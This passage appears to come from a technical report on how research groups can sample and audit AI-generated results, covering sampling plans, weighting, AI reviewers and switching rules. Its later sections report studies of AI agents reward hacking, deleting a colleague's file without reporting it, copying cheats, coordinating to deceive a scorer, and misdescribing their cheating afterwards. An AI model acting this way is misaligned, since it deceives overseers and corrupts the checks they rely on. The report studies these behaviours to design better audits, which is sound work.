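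In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn existing mathematics problems into short programs that generate new, harder problems and compute the answers. Experts checked all 2,299 new problems and accepted 1,733, or 75%. The faults included programs that mishandled boundary cases, wording with two possible readings, and numbers that made a problem trivial. The team corrected the code, the wording or the permitted range of numbers, then repeated the checks on each corrected problem. This recovered another 454 problems and raised the usable share to 95%.

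After a repair, the group should draw a new random sample from the whole batch, since a change to shared code can also break results that used to be right. It shouldn't draw a new sample if it hasn't repaired anything. A batch with 5% errors passes the 50-check plan 28% of the time, but about 63% of the time if the group draws up to three separate samples and accepts the first that passes.

### Results that share code

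Standard sampling plans assume that faults occur independently. BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, a British edition of an international standard, states this assumption explicitly. AI-made analyses often break it. An agent may write one pipeline (the code that turns raw data into results) and use it for dozens of results. If the pipeline treats 999, a code for missing data, as a measurement, all of those results may be wrong.

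Vets sample animals that live in herds and have to correct for the same thing. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the usual correction, the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items sampled from each cluster, such as a herd or a pipeline, and ρ measures how alike items in the same cluster are, from 0 (no more alike than items from different clusters) to 1 (always right or wrong together). Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent checks. The first section used the same formula for the hospital's four blood readings per patient, taking the square root to correct the uncertainty.

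Suppose a group checks 60 results, ten from each of six pipelines, and finds no errors. If ρ, the correlation between errors in the same pipeline, is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5 and the 60 checks provide about as much information as 11 independent ones. They rule out error rates above roughly 24%, whereas 60 independent checks would rule out rates above roughly 5%. The 24% figure is approximate because the design effect describes the precision of an estimate, not the chance of a clean sample, but it indicates how much the group could overestimate its evidence by treating the checks as independent.

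With one result from each of 60 pipelines, m is 1 and there is no loss. Checkers then sample pipelines, and each pipeline's chance of selection should be proportional to the number of results it produces. Otherwise, if some pipelines produce many more results than others, the sample will estimate the share of faulty pipelines instead of the share of wrong results.

A group with only one or two pipelines can't do this and would learn more by reading the code closely than by checking 59 outputs. It should still check a few outputs from unusual inputs, such as data from a clinic that writes 888 for a missing sample.

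The correction for results that share a program can be small. Cheng and colleagues also made easier variants that kept the original calculation but changed the numbers or wording. Experts solved 209 of these without seeing the code and found no errors. If the variants are independent, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.4%. But they came from only 149 answer programs, and counting each program once raises the limit to 2.0%. The increase is small because the team drew at most two variants from each program.

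### Checkers who miss errors

A clean sample can also mean that the checker missed an error. If a check catches an error with probability d, a random result is both wrong and caught with probability dr, so the condition becomes (1 − dr)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

| Share of errors the check catches | Clean checks needed to rule out a 5% error rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 59 |
| 80% | 74 |
| 60% | 99 |
| 50% | 119 |
| 25% | 239 |

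Rare errors are even harder to find when the checker is imperfect. If the checker catches 80% of errors, the group that wanted a 95% chance of finding at least one of two errors among 200 results would have to check 195 results instead of 155. If the checker catches 75%, even checking all 200 once wouldn't be enough.

The lower rows of the table are realistic for reviewers who only read a manuscript. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite controlled trials in which human reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had inserted, and training helped little. At those detection rates, ruling out a 5% error rate would take about 180 to 240 reviews that find no errors. A statistician who redoes the analysis from raw data should do better, but a group would have to measure how much better.

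AI reviewers vary widely in how many errors they catch. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that an AI checker caught 60% of 90 planted mistakes in AI papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which used astrophysics and machine-learning papers, the strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors, while the weakest caught fewer than 5% of even the blatant ones.

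These rates depend on the errors the researchers chose to plant. Litvak's first set was so easy that the test couldn't distinguish between models, and nobody knows how closely the final set resembles the mistakes in real papers. A group that plants obvious faults in its own work will overestimate d.

Checking more results doesn't help with a type of error that the checker never catches. In Litvak's test, there were seven errors that no system caught, and all seven were omissions. In one, Litvak had deleted a paper's statement that it reported every measure and exclusion, and no system flagged that the researchers might have left some out. An agent that reports only one subgroup out of twenty leaves the same kind of gap, so a thousand reviews that found no errors in its reports would be little evidence of how often it does this.

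Using several AI reviewers may help, depending on how the group combines their findings. Litvak's systems missed different errors, so together they caught 93 when a catch by any one of them counted. Majority voting helps much less. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives a design effect of about 4.1, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Counting every flag avoids this problem but produces more false alarms, which Litvak did not measure.

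False alarms can make a sampling plan reject good batches. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 5% of correct results. A batch with no errors will then pass the plan of 50 checks and one allowed error only 28% of the time, as often as a batch with 5% errors would pass with a perfect checker. A person should therefore confirm each flag before it counts against the batch.

To estimate an error rate from unconfirmed flags, a group can correct for both kinds of mistake. If the checker flags a share f of results, catches a share d of errors and wrongly flags a share a of correct results, then

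r = (f − a) / (d − a)

With f at 10%, d at 80% and a at 5%, the estimated error rate is 6.7%.

The correction is only as good as the estimates of d and a, and people have to check many results to obtain those. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this takes less human checking than estimating the error rate directly from a random sample. Eight models judged one another's answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions, which made 56 pairings of a judge with a model. Measuring the judge's error rates would have taken fewer human checks than the random sample in only six pairings, and in none on a second test with images. Many judges agreed with the answer key most of the time but accepted too many wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about GPT-5.5's answers 84% of the time, yet using it would have required about four times as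 many human checks as the random sample. Open-ended analyses may give different figures, but a group that wants to know its error rate should probably have people check a random sample before it tries to calibrate an AI checker.

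## How should a limited number of checks be divided among unequal results?

The plans in the last section treat every result alike, but in most batches some results are more likely to be wrong than others, and some errors do far more harm. A group checks results both to catch errors before anyone acts on them and to learn how often the system is wrong, and these two aims usually call for checking different results.

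### One batch, two aims

Suppose a group's agents produce 2,000 results in three tiers, and its experts have time to check 100. All the numbers are invented. Each check takes the same amount of time and is always correct.

| Tier | Results | Error rate | Wrong results | Loss from each wrong result | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1,400 | 2% | 28 | $50 | $1,400 |
| Intermediate | 500 | 10% | 50 | $500 | $25,000 |
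| Critical | 100 | 30% | 30 | $10,000 | $300,000 |

In all, 108 results are wrong, or 5.4% of the batch. The group can estimate this error rate by stratified sampling, drawing a separate random sample from each tier. It then weights the error rate found in each sample by that tier's share of the batch, which is 70%, 25% or 5%.

A tier needs more checks if it is large, or if its results are a more even mix of right and wrong. The Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, combines the two. It gives each tier checks in proportion to

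N × √(p(1 − p))

where N is the number of results in the tier and p is its error rate. This comes to 196 for the routine tier, 150 for the intermediate and 46 for the critical, so the 100 checks divide into about 50, 38 and 12. If checks in one tier take longer, the group divides that tier's figure by the square root of the time per check.

With this allocation, the estimated error rate has a standard error (the estimate's typical distance from the truth) of 1.9 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 132 checks to get the same standard error.

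Using the formula requires guessing the error rates first, but a poor guess may not matter much. Choi and colleagues sorted GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions into groups by the model's own confidence, then simulated audits of 200 answers. The audits' estimates were typically off by 2.41 points under a Neyman allocation based on the true error rates, and by 2.46 points when each group got checks in proportion to its size. Dividing the checks equally gave an error of 4.56 points, because it assigned too many to groups with few answers. That was worse than not sorting at all, since a simple random sample would have been off by about 2.8 points. The confidence scores didn't need to be calibrated, because they only determined which group an answer belonged to.

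The Neyman allocation is poor at catching errors, however. In the invented batch, it finds only about 8 of the 108 errors and leaves 88 critical results unchecked. Checking a critical result prevents an average loss of $3,000, compared with $50 for an intermediate result and $1 for a routine one. The group would therefore prevent the most loss by using all 100 checks on the critical tier, which would find all 30 errors there and avoid $300,000 of the $326,400 expected loss.

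But the group would learn nothing about the other 1,900 results. Choi and colleagues show how to calculate the range of overall error rates that such an audit alone leaves possible. Here the range runs from 1.5%, if all the unchecked results were right, to 96.5%, if they were all wrong. The group chose its tiers using earlier estimates, and it could not tell if those estimates went out of date. If a change to shared code raised the intermediate tier's error rate from 10% to 50%, the expected loss would grow by $100,000 per batch, but the checks would look the same.

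### A random audit in every tier

The group can avoid this by setting aside part of the budget for a random audit of each tier. The table compares one such split with the other allocations.

| Checks (routine / intermediate / critical) | Errors found, on average | Loss avoided | Standard error of the overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to tier size: 70 / 25 / 5 | 5.4 | $16,000 | 2.1 points |
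| Neyman: 50 / 38 / 12 | 8.4 | $38,000 | 1.9 points |
| Critical only: 0 / 0 / 100 | 30 | $300,000 | no estimate |
| Split: 10 / 10 / 80 | 25.2 | $241,000 | 3.9 points |

Ten checks are enough to notice a large change. If the group investigates whenever three or more of the ten intermediate results are wrong, it will notice a rise in the error rate to 50% about 95% of the time, and will investigate needlessly in about 7% of ordinary batches. Ten checks reveal little about small changes in the routine tier, but the group can combine checks from several batches.

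The audit leaves 20 critical results unchecked, and on average six of them are wrong, at a cost of $60,000. The group can reduce this cost by using one of the signals described earlier, such as a confidence score, to skip the critical results that look safest. If only one of the 20 skipped results is wrong, the audit costs about $10,000 per batch. It would then be worthwhile if it prevented a $100,000 fault in more than about one batch in ten. The group should still check a few of the safe-looking results at random to test the signal.

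The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) pursues the two aims separately. It audits a stratified random sample of about 15,000 tax returns a year to estimate how much tax people fail to report, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022). A separate programme selects returns that look suspicious and tries to collect the unpaid tax. The rule for re-reading cervical smears instead combines random and targeted cases in a single sample.

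### Weighting the checks

The group can also use targeted checks in the estimate if it corrects for how it chose them. In the split budget, about 25 of the 100 checked results are wrong, but this rate is far above the error rate for all the results because most of the checks went to the worst tier.

The correction is called inverse-probability weighting. Each checked result counts as 1 divided by its chance of selection. If the group draws at random within tiers, a critical result has an 80% chance and counts as 1.25 results. An intermediate result has a 2% chance and counts as 50, and a routine result has a chance of 1 in 140 and counts as 140. The expected findings are 24 critical errors, one intermediate error and 0.2 routine errors, so the estimated total is

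24 × 1.25 + 1 × 50 + 0.2 × 140 = 108

which is the true number. With tiers, this is the same calculation as weighting each tier's error rate by its size. The method also works if every result has its own chance of selection, for example one that rises with a risk score.

The group has to set and record each result's chance of being checked before drawing the sample, and no chance can be zero. An expert who picks whatever looks odd can't say afterwards how likely each pick was, so nobody can correct for those picks. Very small chances also make the estimate less precise. Under the split budget, a single routine error adds 140 to the estimated number of errors, or 7 percentage points to the estimated error rate, which is why the split gives an estimate only half as precise as the Neyman allocation does. A group can limit this effect by setting a minimum chance for every result.

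Henderson and colleagues tested how much is lost this way in practice. They treated the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a population whose true answers were known, and used several methods to choose 600 returns a year from it. Their own method grouped returns by predicted underpayment, picked riskier groups more often, and drew at random within the chosen group, so every return had a known chance of being chosen.

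| Method | Underpaid tax found | Average bias of the estimate | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Random selection weighted by risk | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |

The two targeted methods did not differ significantly in how much they found, and both found more than three times as much as random selection. Weighting removed almost all the bias, but the weighted estimate varied so much that in a single run it could easily be further from the truth than the unweighted one. Averaging over several years would reduce this variation but not the unweighted estimate's bias. So a group that needs a good estimate from every batch should run a larger random audit, while one that can wait to combine batches can rely more on weighting.

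Choosing audits by highest prediction alone gave a bias of 16.4%. A simpler mixture that chose a tenth of them at random also helped, reducing the bias to 6.1%.

### Sampling in proportion to value

Financial auditors face a similar problem with transactions of very different sizes. They often want to know how much of the money is misstated, rather than how many entries are. The usual solution, described in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023), is to make each transaction's chance of selection proportional to its recorded value. A $10,000 invoice is then 100 times as likely to be drawn as a $100 one.

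The weights also become simple, because a large invoice matters more to the total but is more likely to be drawn, and these effects cancel. If the auditor uses the same chances for every draw, the average misstated share among the sampled transactions is an unbiased estimate of the misstated share of all the money.

A research group can divide its checks in proportion to the loss each result would cause if wrong, instead of its dollar value. In the invented batch, the losses would total $1.32 million if every result were wrong. The critical tier accounts for 76% of that, the intermediate tier for 19% and the routine tier for 5%, so 100 checks would divide into about 76, 19 and 5. On average, about 25 of the checked results would be wrong. The group would therefore estimate that wrong results could cause about 25% of the $1.32 million in losses, or $330,000, which is close to the true figure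 of $326,400.

This split is convenient because it requires no estimate of the error rates. It puts most checks where a mistake would cause large losses and still gives every tier some random checks. The resulting estimate of the overall error rate is imprecise, with a standard error of 4.7 points, but a group that cares mainly about losses may not need a better one.

The method depends on the recorded values, so an auditor can't select a transaction that the company never recorded. In research, the equivalent is a result that someone has filed as routine although a colleague is about to use it to set a dose. It would have the same small chance of being checked as any other routine result.

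Shekhar and colleagues also consider AI predictions of how badly each transaction is misstated. If the predictions are known to be accurate, the auditor can draw transactions to check in proportion to their value times their predicted misstatement. This reduced the number of checks in simulations. If the predictions' accuracy is unknown, the auditor can keep drawing by value and use the predictions only to adjust the estimate. The adjustment shrinks when the predictions are unrelated to the findings, so bad predictions do little harm.

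### A few human checks, many AI judgments

An AI reviewer can judge every result in a batch, but it makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), uses a small number of human checks to correct the average of many AI judgments. The estimate is the AI's average judgment on the large set, minus the average amount by which its judgments exceed human ones on a random sample that both have judged.

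Suppose an AI reviewer judges 10,000 results and calls 8% of them wrong. A person checks another 400 results drawn at random from the same batch and finds 40 wrong. The AI flagged 28 of those 40, missed the other 12, and flagged 4 correct results. It therefore undercounted by 8 in 400, or 2 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 8% + 2% = 10%.

The human checks alone would also have given 10%, but with a wider margin of error. The 95% interval for the corrected estimate is

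estimate ± 1.96 × √(V₁/n + V₂/N)

where V₁ is the variance of the difference between the AI's judgments and the human ones, V₂ is the variance of the AI's judgments, n is 400 and N is 10,000. This gives a margin of 2.0 points, compared with 2.9 for the human checks alone. A person would have had to check about 850 results to do as well without the AI.

The gain depends on how often the AI reviewer is wrong compared with how often the results are wrong. A reviewer that catches half the errors in this batch and raises an equal number of false alarms is right 90% of the time, but so is one that never flags anything. With such a reviewer, the method would give a slightly wider margin of error than the 400 human checks alone. When errors are rare, an AI reviewer has to be very accurate to help, which fits Choi and colleagues' finding that few of their AI judges would have saved human work.

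*PPI++* (2023) partly addresses this problem by giving the AI's judgments less weight when they are less informative. With the best weight and enough AI judgments, even the reviewer that catches half the errors would reduce the number of human checks needed by about a fifth. In a test on deforestation in the Amazon, human labels alone beat the original method when few unlabelled images were available, and the weighted version beat both.

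The weight has to come from the human checks, which can cause problems when there are few checks. *No Free Lunch* (2025) tested a version that uses the same checks to choose the weight and make the estimate. With small samples of proteins and galaxies, its intervals contained the true value less often than ordinary intervals did. Choosing the weight on one part of the sample and applying it to another avoided most of the problem.

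*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) uses housing data to show that confidence intervals come out too narrow if the same data are used to train the AI and to correct it. So a group that tunes its AI reviewer's prompt on 400 checked results needs to check different results for the correction. The paper also finds that no version of the method gives a sound estimate if the chance that a human checks a result depends on the answer, for example because experts mostly open results that turn out to be wrong. In that case, the human checks alone are misleading too.

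*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for estimating in advance how many human checks a group will need. However many checks the group makes, the method estimates only how many results are wrong, not which ones, so it serves the second aim but not the first.

### Audits that adapt as they go

In all these methods, the group can set the chances of selection before the audit starts, or change them as findings come in. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) proposes that people mostly check the items on which a model is uncertain, and that the estimate rely on the model where it is confident. Inverse-probability weights keep the estimate unbiased. However, *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) points out that a model's uncertainty is hard to measure, and that the number of checks saved depends on whether the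 measured uncertainty reflects the model's actual errors.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the audit itself to learn where human checks are most useful. The method audits items at random until it has at least 30 human labels. It then predicts how uncertain the human verdict on each new item is, given all the AI judges' outputs. Items with more uncertain verdicts get a higher chance of an audit, much as in the Neyman allocation, and every item keeps a minimum chance.

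One test of this method used Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbots' answers, to estimate how often an AI judge agreed with people. The method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with 1,100 for the next best method. On two other datasets, about political articles and misinformation, it needed 15% to 17% fewer labels to reach the same width.

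Gao and colleagues also compared ways to choose what to audit in a simulation. Concentrating on items where the AI judges were unsure did no better than auditing at random, and concentrating on items where the judges disagreed did much worse. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that answers are more often wrong when a model's runs disagree, because disagreement can help a checker find errors and still be a poor guide to where a human label would improve the estimate. The results depended on how the researchers built the simulated data, so disagreement might work better on other data.

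An audit can also adapt its checks to find types of result on which the system does badly. The betting method of Zhou and colleagues, described in the last section, does this. They tested it on an AI system that reads clinical notes and records facts about patients' lives, such as whether they have stable housing or use drugs. People had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 comparisons. The AI agreed with their labels 88% of the time overall, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%.

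Zhou and colleagues set the required level of agreement at 83%, and the system would have passed if judged by its average. The auditing program was given a numerical summary of each query's text but not the category labels. After each result, it updated its prediction of where the system was weak and checked there next. It learned to sample the weak categories most often, and it needed fewer checks to show that the system fell short than fixed-plan audits that also weren't told which categories were weak. An auditor given that information from the start needed even fewer, so a group should tell the auditor about any weaknesses it already suspects.

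Passing such an audit is weaker evidence than failing it, because a pass shows only that this auditor did not find a weak spot within its budget. In simulations, auditors that sampled evenly from every known group often passed a system that had a weakness. Similarly, a research group could see 83% agreement across all results even though one type of analysis is usually wrong, and an audit would reveal this only if the auditor checked that type.

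### Looking before the audit is finished

Ordinary confidence intervals, like the fixed sampling plans in the last section, become unreliable if the checker uses the findings so far to decide when to stop. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true error rate if the checker calculates it once, at a sample size fixed beforehand. If the checker calculates one after each of ten equal stages, the chance that at least one misses is about 19%. A checker who keeps recalculating as the sample grows is certain to get an interval that misses eventually, and may stop then.

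An anytime-valid method produces a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one after each check. With 95% probability, every interval in the series contains the true value. The guarantee therefore holds even if the checker looks after each result and stops for any reason, including because the answer is convenient.

*RiLACS* (2021) applies this to elections. Officials draw ballots at random and update the interval for the winner's share. They can confirm the outcome as soon as the whole interval lies on the winner's side. The chance of confirming a wrong outcome stays below a limit chosen in advance. A research group could accept a batch in the same way once the whole interval for its error rate lies below, say, 5%.

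These intervals are wider than ordinary ones. In the simulation by Gao and colleagues, people checked about a fifth of 10,000 items, and the final anytime-valid interval was 5.4 points wide, compared with 3.4 points for an ordinary interval calculated once at the end. A group that fixed its sample size in advance could have got an ordinary interval 5.4 points wide with about 40% of the checks. The anytime-valid method is worth using despite its wider intervals when the group may be able to stop early, or when it may not be able to resist looking at the results before checking is finished.

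### Results that a filter discarded

Many groups use software to filter results before a person sees them. The software may reject candidate proofs, drop unpromising compounds or screen out irrelevant studies. If people check only the results it kept, they can find the bad ones it let through but not the good ones it rejected.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that no number of checks on the kept results can put a useful upper limit on how many good ones the filter missed. To get such a limit, the group has to sample the discarded results. Ruling out m or more missed results among N₀ discarded ones takes a number of checks roughly proportional to N₀/m.

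Suppose a group uses a filter that discards 9,000 of 10,000 compounds. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 90 of the discarded compounds are good, the group has to test just under 300 of them at random and find no good ones. To show that fewer than 9 are good, it has to test about 2,550 and again find none. Adapting the audit as results come in doesn't remove this requirement. The group may find more lost compounds by testing those that only just failed the filter, but it can't learn from those tests how many good ones the filter ranked near the bottom.

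Even a low limit may not be reassuring if good results are rare. If only 100 of the 10,000 compounds are good, showing that the filter missed fewer than 50 means only that it kept more than half of the good ones. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also require the group to settle on the filter before looking at the audit. If the group changes the filter because of the audit, it needs a new sample.

Sometimes the audit would take almost as much work as doing without the filter. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidate proofs, OSVerify without extra training would discard about 550, including two or three correct ones. Even with three, an expert would have to review about 350 of the discarded proofs for a 95% chance of finding a correct one. In such cases it may be better to mix proofs known to be correct into the filter's input and count how many it rejects, although the result will apply only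 to similar proofs.

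## When can checking be reduced, and when must it be restored?

A group that finds few errors in batch after batch will want to use its checks elsewhere. Mo would check agents less after enough good results, but doesn't say how many are enough. Manufacturers have explicit rules for this, which a research group can copy as long as it knows when a good record no longer justifies lighter checking.

### How a supplier earns lighter inspection

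An acceptance sampling plan judges one batch at a time. The standard ISO 2859-1 adds switching rules, which make the plan stricter or more lenient depending on how earlier batches did. The buyer sets an acceptance quality limit, which ISO defines as the worst tolerable quality level, and starts with normal inspection. Tightened inspection makes a batch harder to accept, while reduced inspection usually means a smaller sample. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)* lists the conditions for each switch in a closely related American military standard:

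| Current inspection | What happens | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 of 5 consecutive batches fail | Tightened |
| Normal | 10 consecutive batches pass | Reduced |
| Tightened | 5 consecutive batches pass | Normal |
| Tightened | 5 consecutive batches go by without a return to normal | Stop inspection |
| Reduced | 1 batch fails | Normal |

A supplier needs ten good batches to earn reduced inspection and loses it after one bad batch. Under the ISO standard, tightening inspections is automatic, but whoever is responsible for inspections can decline to reduce them. If inspection stops, it doesn't resume until the producer improves the process.

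The third edition of the standard also includes skip-lot sampling, in which the buyer accepts some batches without inspection. This is allowed only if the producer and the product both qualify and the previous ten batches met set criteria. An inspector then examines two batches in every five, chosen at random. ISO intends skip-lot sampling for producers that already have effective quality controls.

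### A run of AI-made batches

Suppose a group's agent produces 1,000 similar analyses a week, and the group uses the plan from the section on batches, which checks 50 results and allows one error. It adds a stricter plan and a more lenient one:

| Plan | Batch passes if 1% of results are wrong | Batch passes if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Normal: check 50, allow 1 | 91% of the time | 28% |
| Tightened: check 80, allow 1 | 81% | 9% |
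| Reduced: check 20, allow 1 | 98% | 74% |

An agent with a 5% error rate has about a three-in-a-million chance of passing ten batches in a row and earning reduced inspection by luck. But even an agent with a 1% error rate passes its first ten batches only 39% of the time. On average, it needs at least 17 batches to get ten passes in a row, or about four months of weekly batches.

Reduced inspection saves 30 checks per batch but is slower to reveal a problem. If the error rate rises from 1% to 5%, an average of 2.8 bad batches pass before one fails, compared with 0.4 under normal inspection. Those 2.4 extra batches contain about 120 wrong results. If the error rate rises like this once in every 20 batches, reduced inspection saves 600 checks but lets through about 120 more wrong results, or one for every five checks saved. It is then worthwhile only if letting a wrong result through is less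 of a burden to the group than doing five checks.

Skip-lot sampling with the normal plan requires as many checks as the reduced plan, since 50 checks on two of every five batches average 20 per batch. It detects a lasting rise in the error rate to 5% about as quickly, but is worse at catching a single bad batch. If 10% of the results in one batch are wrong, the batch passes 61% of the time under skip-lot sampling and 39% under the reduced plan. Skip-lot sampling makes sense when each batch takes a lot of work to set up for checking, such as rebuilding the computing environment, and no single batch could do much harm.

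### When a record stops counting

These rules assume that the same process produces every batch. For an AI agent, that process includes the model, the prompt, the tools and the kind of data, and a research group may change any of them in an afternoon.

AI models can differ greatly in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. The security start-up Gray Swan measures this in one of the tests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. For example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

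Closely related models also cheat at different rates. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1% (95% interval 1.2% to 7.8%). Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, although Gray Swan's reports on them are dated only six days apart. A new version may well be better, but we can't tell from the old version's record.

A model's record on one kind of failure is weak evidence of how it will do on another. Faisal notes that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest in a test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. None of the test's scenarios is a scientific analysis, so a group can't use the 0.8% figure as the chance that GPT-6.2 Astra gets a result wrong. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public tests itself.

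A small change to a prompt can matter as much as a change of model. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by using a trick their instructions forbade. When the instructions included one extra sentence, saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents working alone used the trick. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 did, but those agents worked in teams, so the sentence may not explain the whole difference.

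Prompts meant to reduce cheating can increase it in some models. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Strict warnings against cheating cut the average cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. Each model did each task once per prompt, so chance may explain some of those four increases.

A new question can change the error rate even if everything else stays the same. In one of Vaid's experiments, on networks of 256 agents, cheating spread to 30% of agents on one programming problem, but on another problem none of 3,055 agents cheated. New data can also change it, as the drug company found when it took a tool trained at a sterile factory to a packaging site. A fault in the checks also invalidates the track record based on them. When Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents repaired their certifying program, about 80 results that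 had passed no longer did.

The safest response to any of these changes is to return to normal inspection and restart the count of batches from zero. But if an agent needs at least 17 weekly batches to qualify for reduced inspection, and its developer replaces the model several times a year, the group will almost never be able to reduce inspection. The PIC/S draft's rule on retesting raises the same difficulty.

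A group can shorten the wait by keeping the old model for routine work, if the developer still offers it. It can also give the new model questions whose answers people have already checked. If the group has 300 checked answers and software finds that the new model's answers differ on 12, a person has to look at only those 12. If the new model is right on all 12, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on its error rate for questions of that kind. This method works for numbers that software can compare, but not for the wording of a conclusion, and it doesn't test the model on new kinds of question.

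A one-off batch has no earlier record to rely on. The standards have separate plans for this case. For example, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Sampling Inspection Procedures* (1995) adopts ISO's plans for isolated batches. A group should likewise choose a plan that is strict enough for an agent whose work it has never seen.

### Errors that are not accidents

An agent's errors, unlike defects in a factory's electronic parts, can depend on how the work is checked, because an agent told to pass a check may find a way to pass without doing the work. In the hospital example, suppose an automated check requires readings from all 200 patients, but two patients never came. An honest agent would report that the check can't be passed, but a cheating one could invent readings for the missing two, and the result would pass.

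Vaid studied how cheating spreads among AI agents, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Most of the agents used one model, GPT-5.6-luna, and many could read a shared record of their teammates' code. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record used it. One possible reason is that a rejected cheat still showed the next agent code that passed the faulty test, which every correct solution failed.

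Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when nobody had labelled the cheat, compared with 82% when the record already showed it as accepted. Handing the work to a new agent also reduced cheating. In a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

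The results may not carry over to scientific analysis, because every task was a programming problem with one faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

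At least one case has occurred outside such experiments. Faisal reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work in isolation during a cybersecurity test. Instead, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

The main danger in relying on an agent's good record is that it may show only that the agent is good at passing the checks. Suppose 10% of results contain a trick that spot checks never catch, but a full independent check catches 90% of the time. If the group fully checks two results in each batch, it has an 85% chance of finding at least one case over ten batches. A group that reduces checking should therefore cut routine checks and keep a few thorough ones.

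A group should make the checks hard to predict by drawing the sample only after the agents have finished and varying which steps a person examines. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents can't see. A group can also keep rejected work out of the agents' shared record, though Vaid has not tested whether this stops agents from copying it.

Asking the agent about its behaviour is not a substitute for checking. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), models that had cheated called their behaviour wrong less than half the time when asked about it afterwards, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Automatic monitoring may also miss some cases, so AISI treats its measured cheating rates as lower bounds.

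Batches made by teams of agents also need a stricter limit for cheating. The normal plan above allows one error, so it would accept a batch in which the checker found one case of cheating. Allowing one error is reasonable for a slip, but not for cheating that other agents may have copied. ISO lets inspectors set a much lower limit for the most serious class of fault, and a group could set the limit for cheating at zero. When it finds a case, the group should search for the same trick in the work of every agent that could have seen it. It should also sample from many teams, as it would from many pipelines.

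### Results in the wrong tier

People can also weaken a checking scheme by putting results in a tier that gets too little checking. The scientist who classifies a result often has to wait for the check or do it themselves, so they have a reason to call the result routine.

In the batch of 2,000 results from the last section, a wrong critical result costs $10,000 and 30% of critical results are wrong. If someone files 10 of the 100 critical results as routine, the expected loss from those 10 is $30,000, while the expected loss from the 1,400 truly routine results is only $1,400. A random audit of 10 results from the routine tier has about a 7% chance of including any of the misfiled results. If it includes one and that result is correct, the auditor may not notice that it was misfiled.

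A separate audit of the tiers would find more of these mistakes with little work, because a person can judge what a result is for without redoing the analysis. At two minutes each, a reviewer could check 200 of the routine results in under seven hours and have about a 78% chance of finding at least one of the ten. The reviewer should not be the person who would have to do the additional checks. They also need to know how the group plans to use each result, which the result itself may not show.

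### Results that people use again

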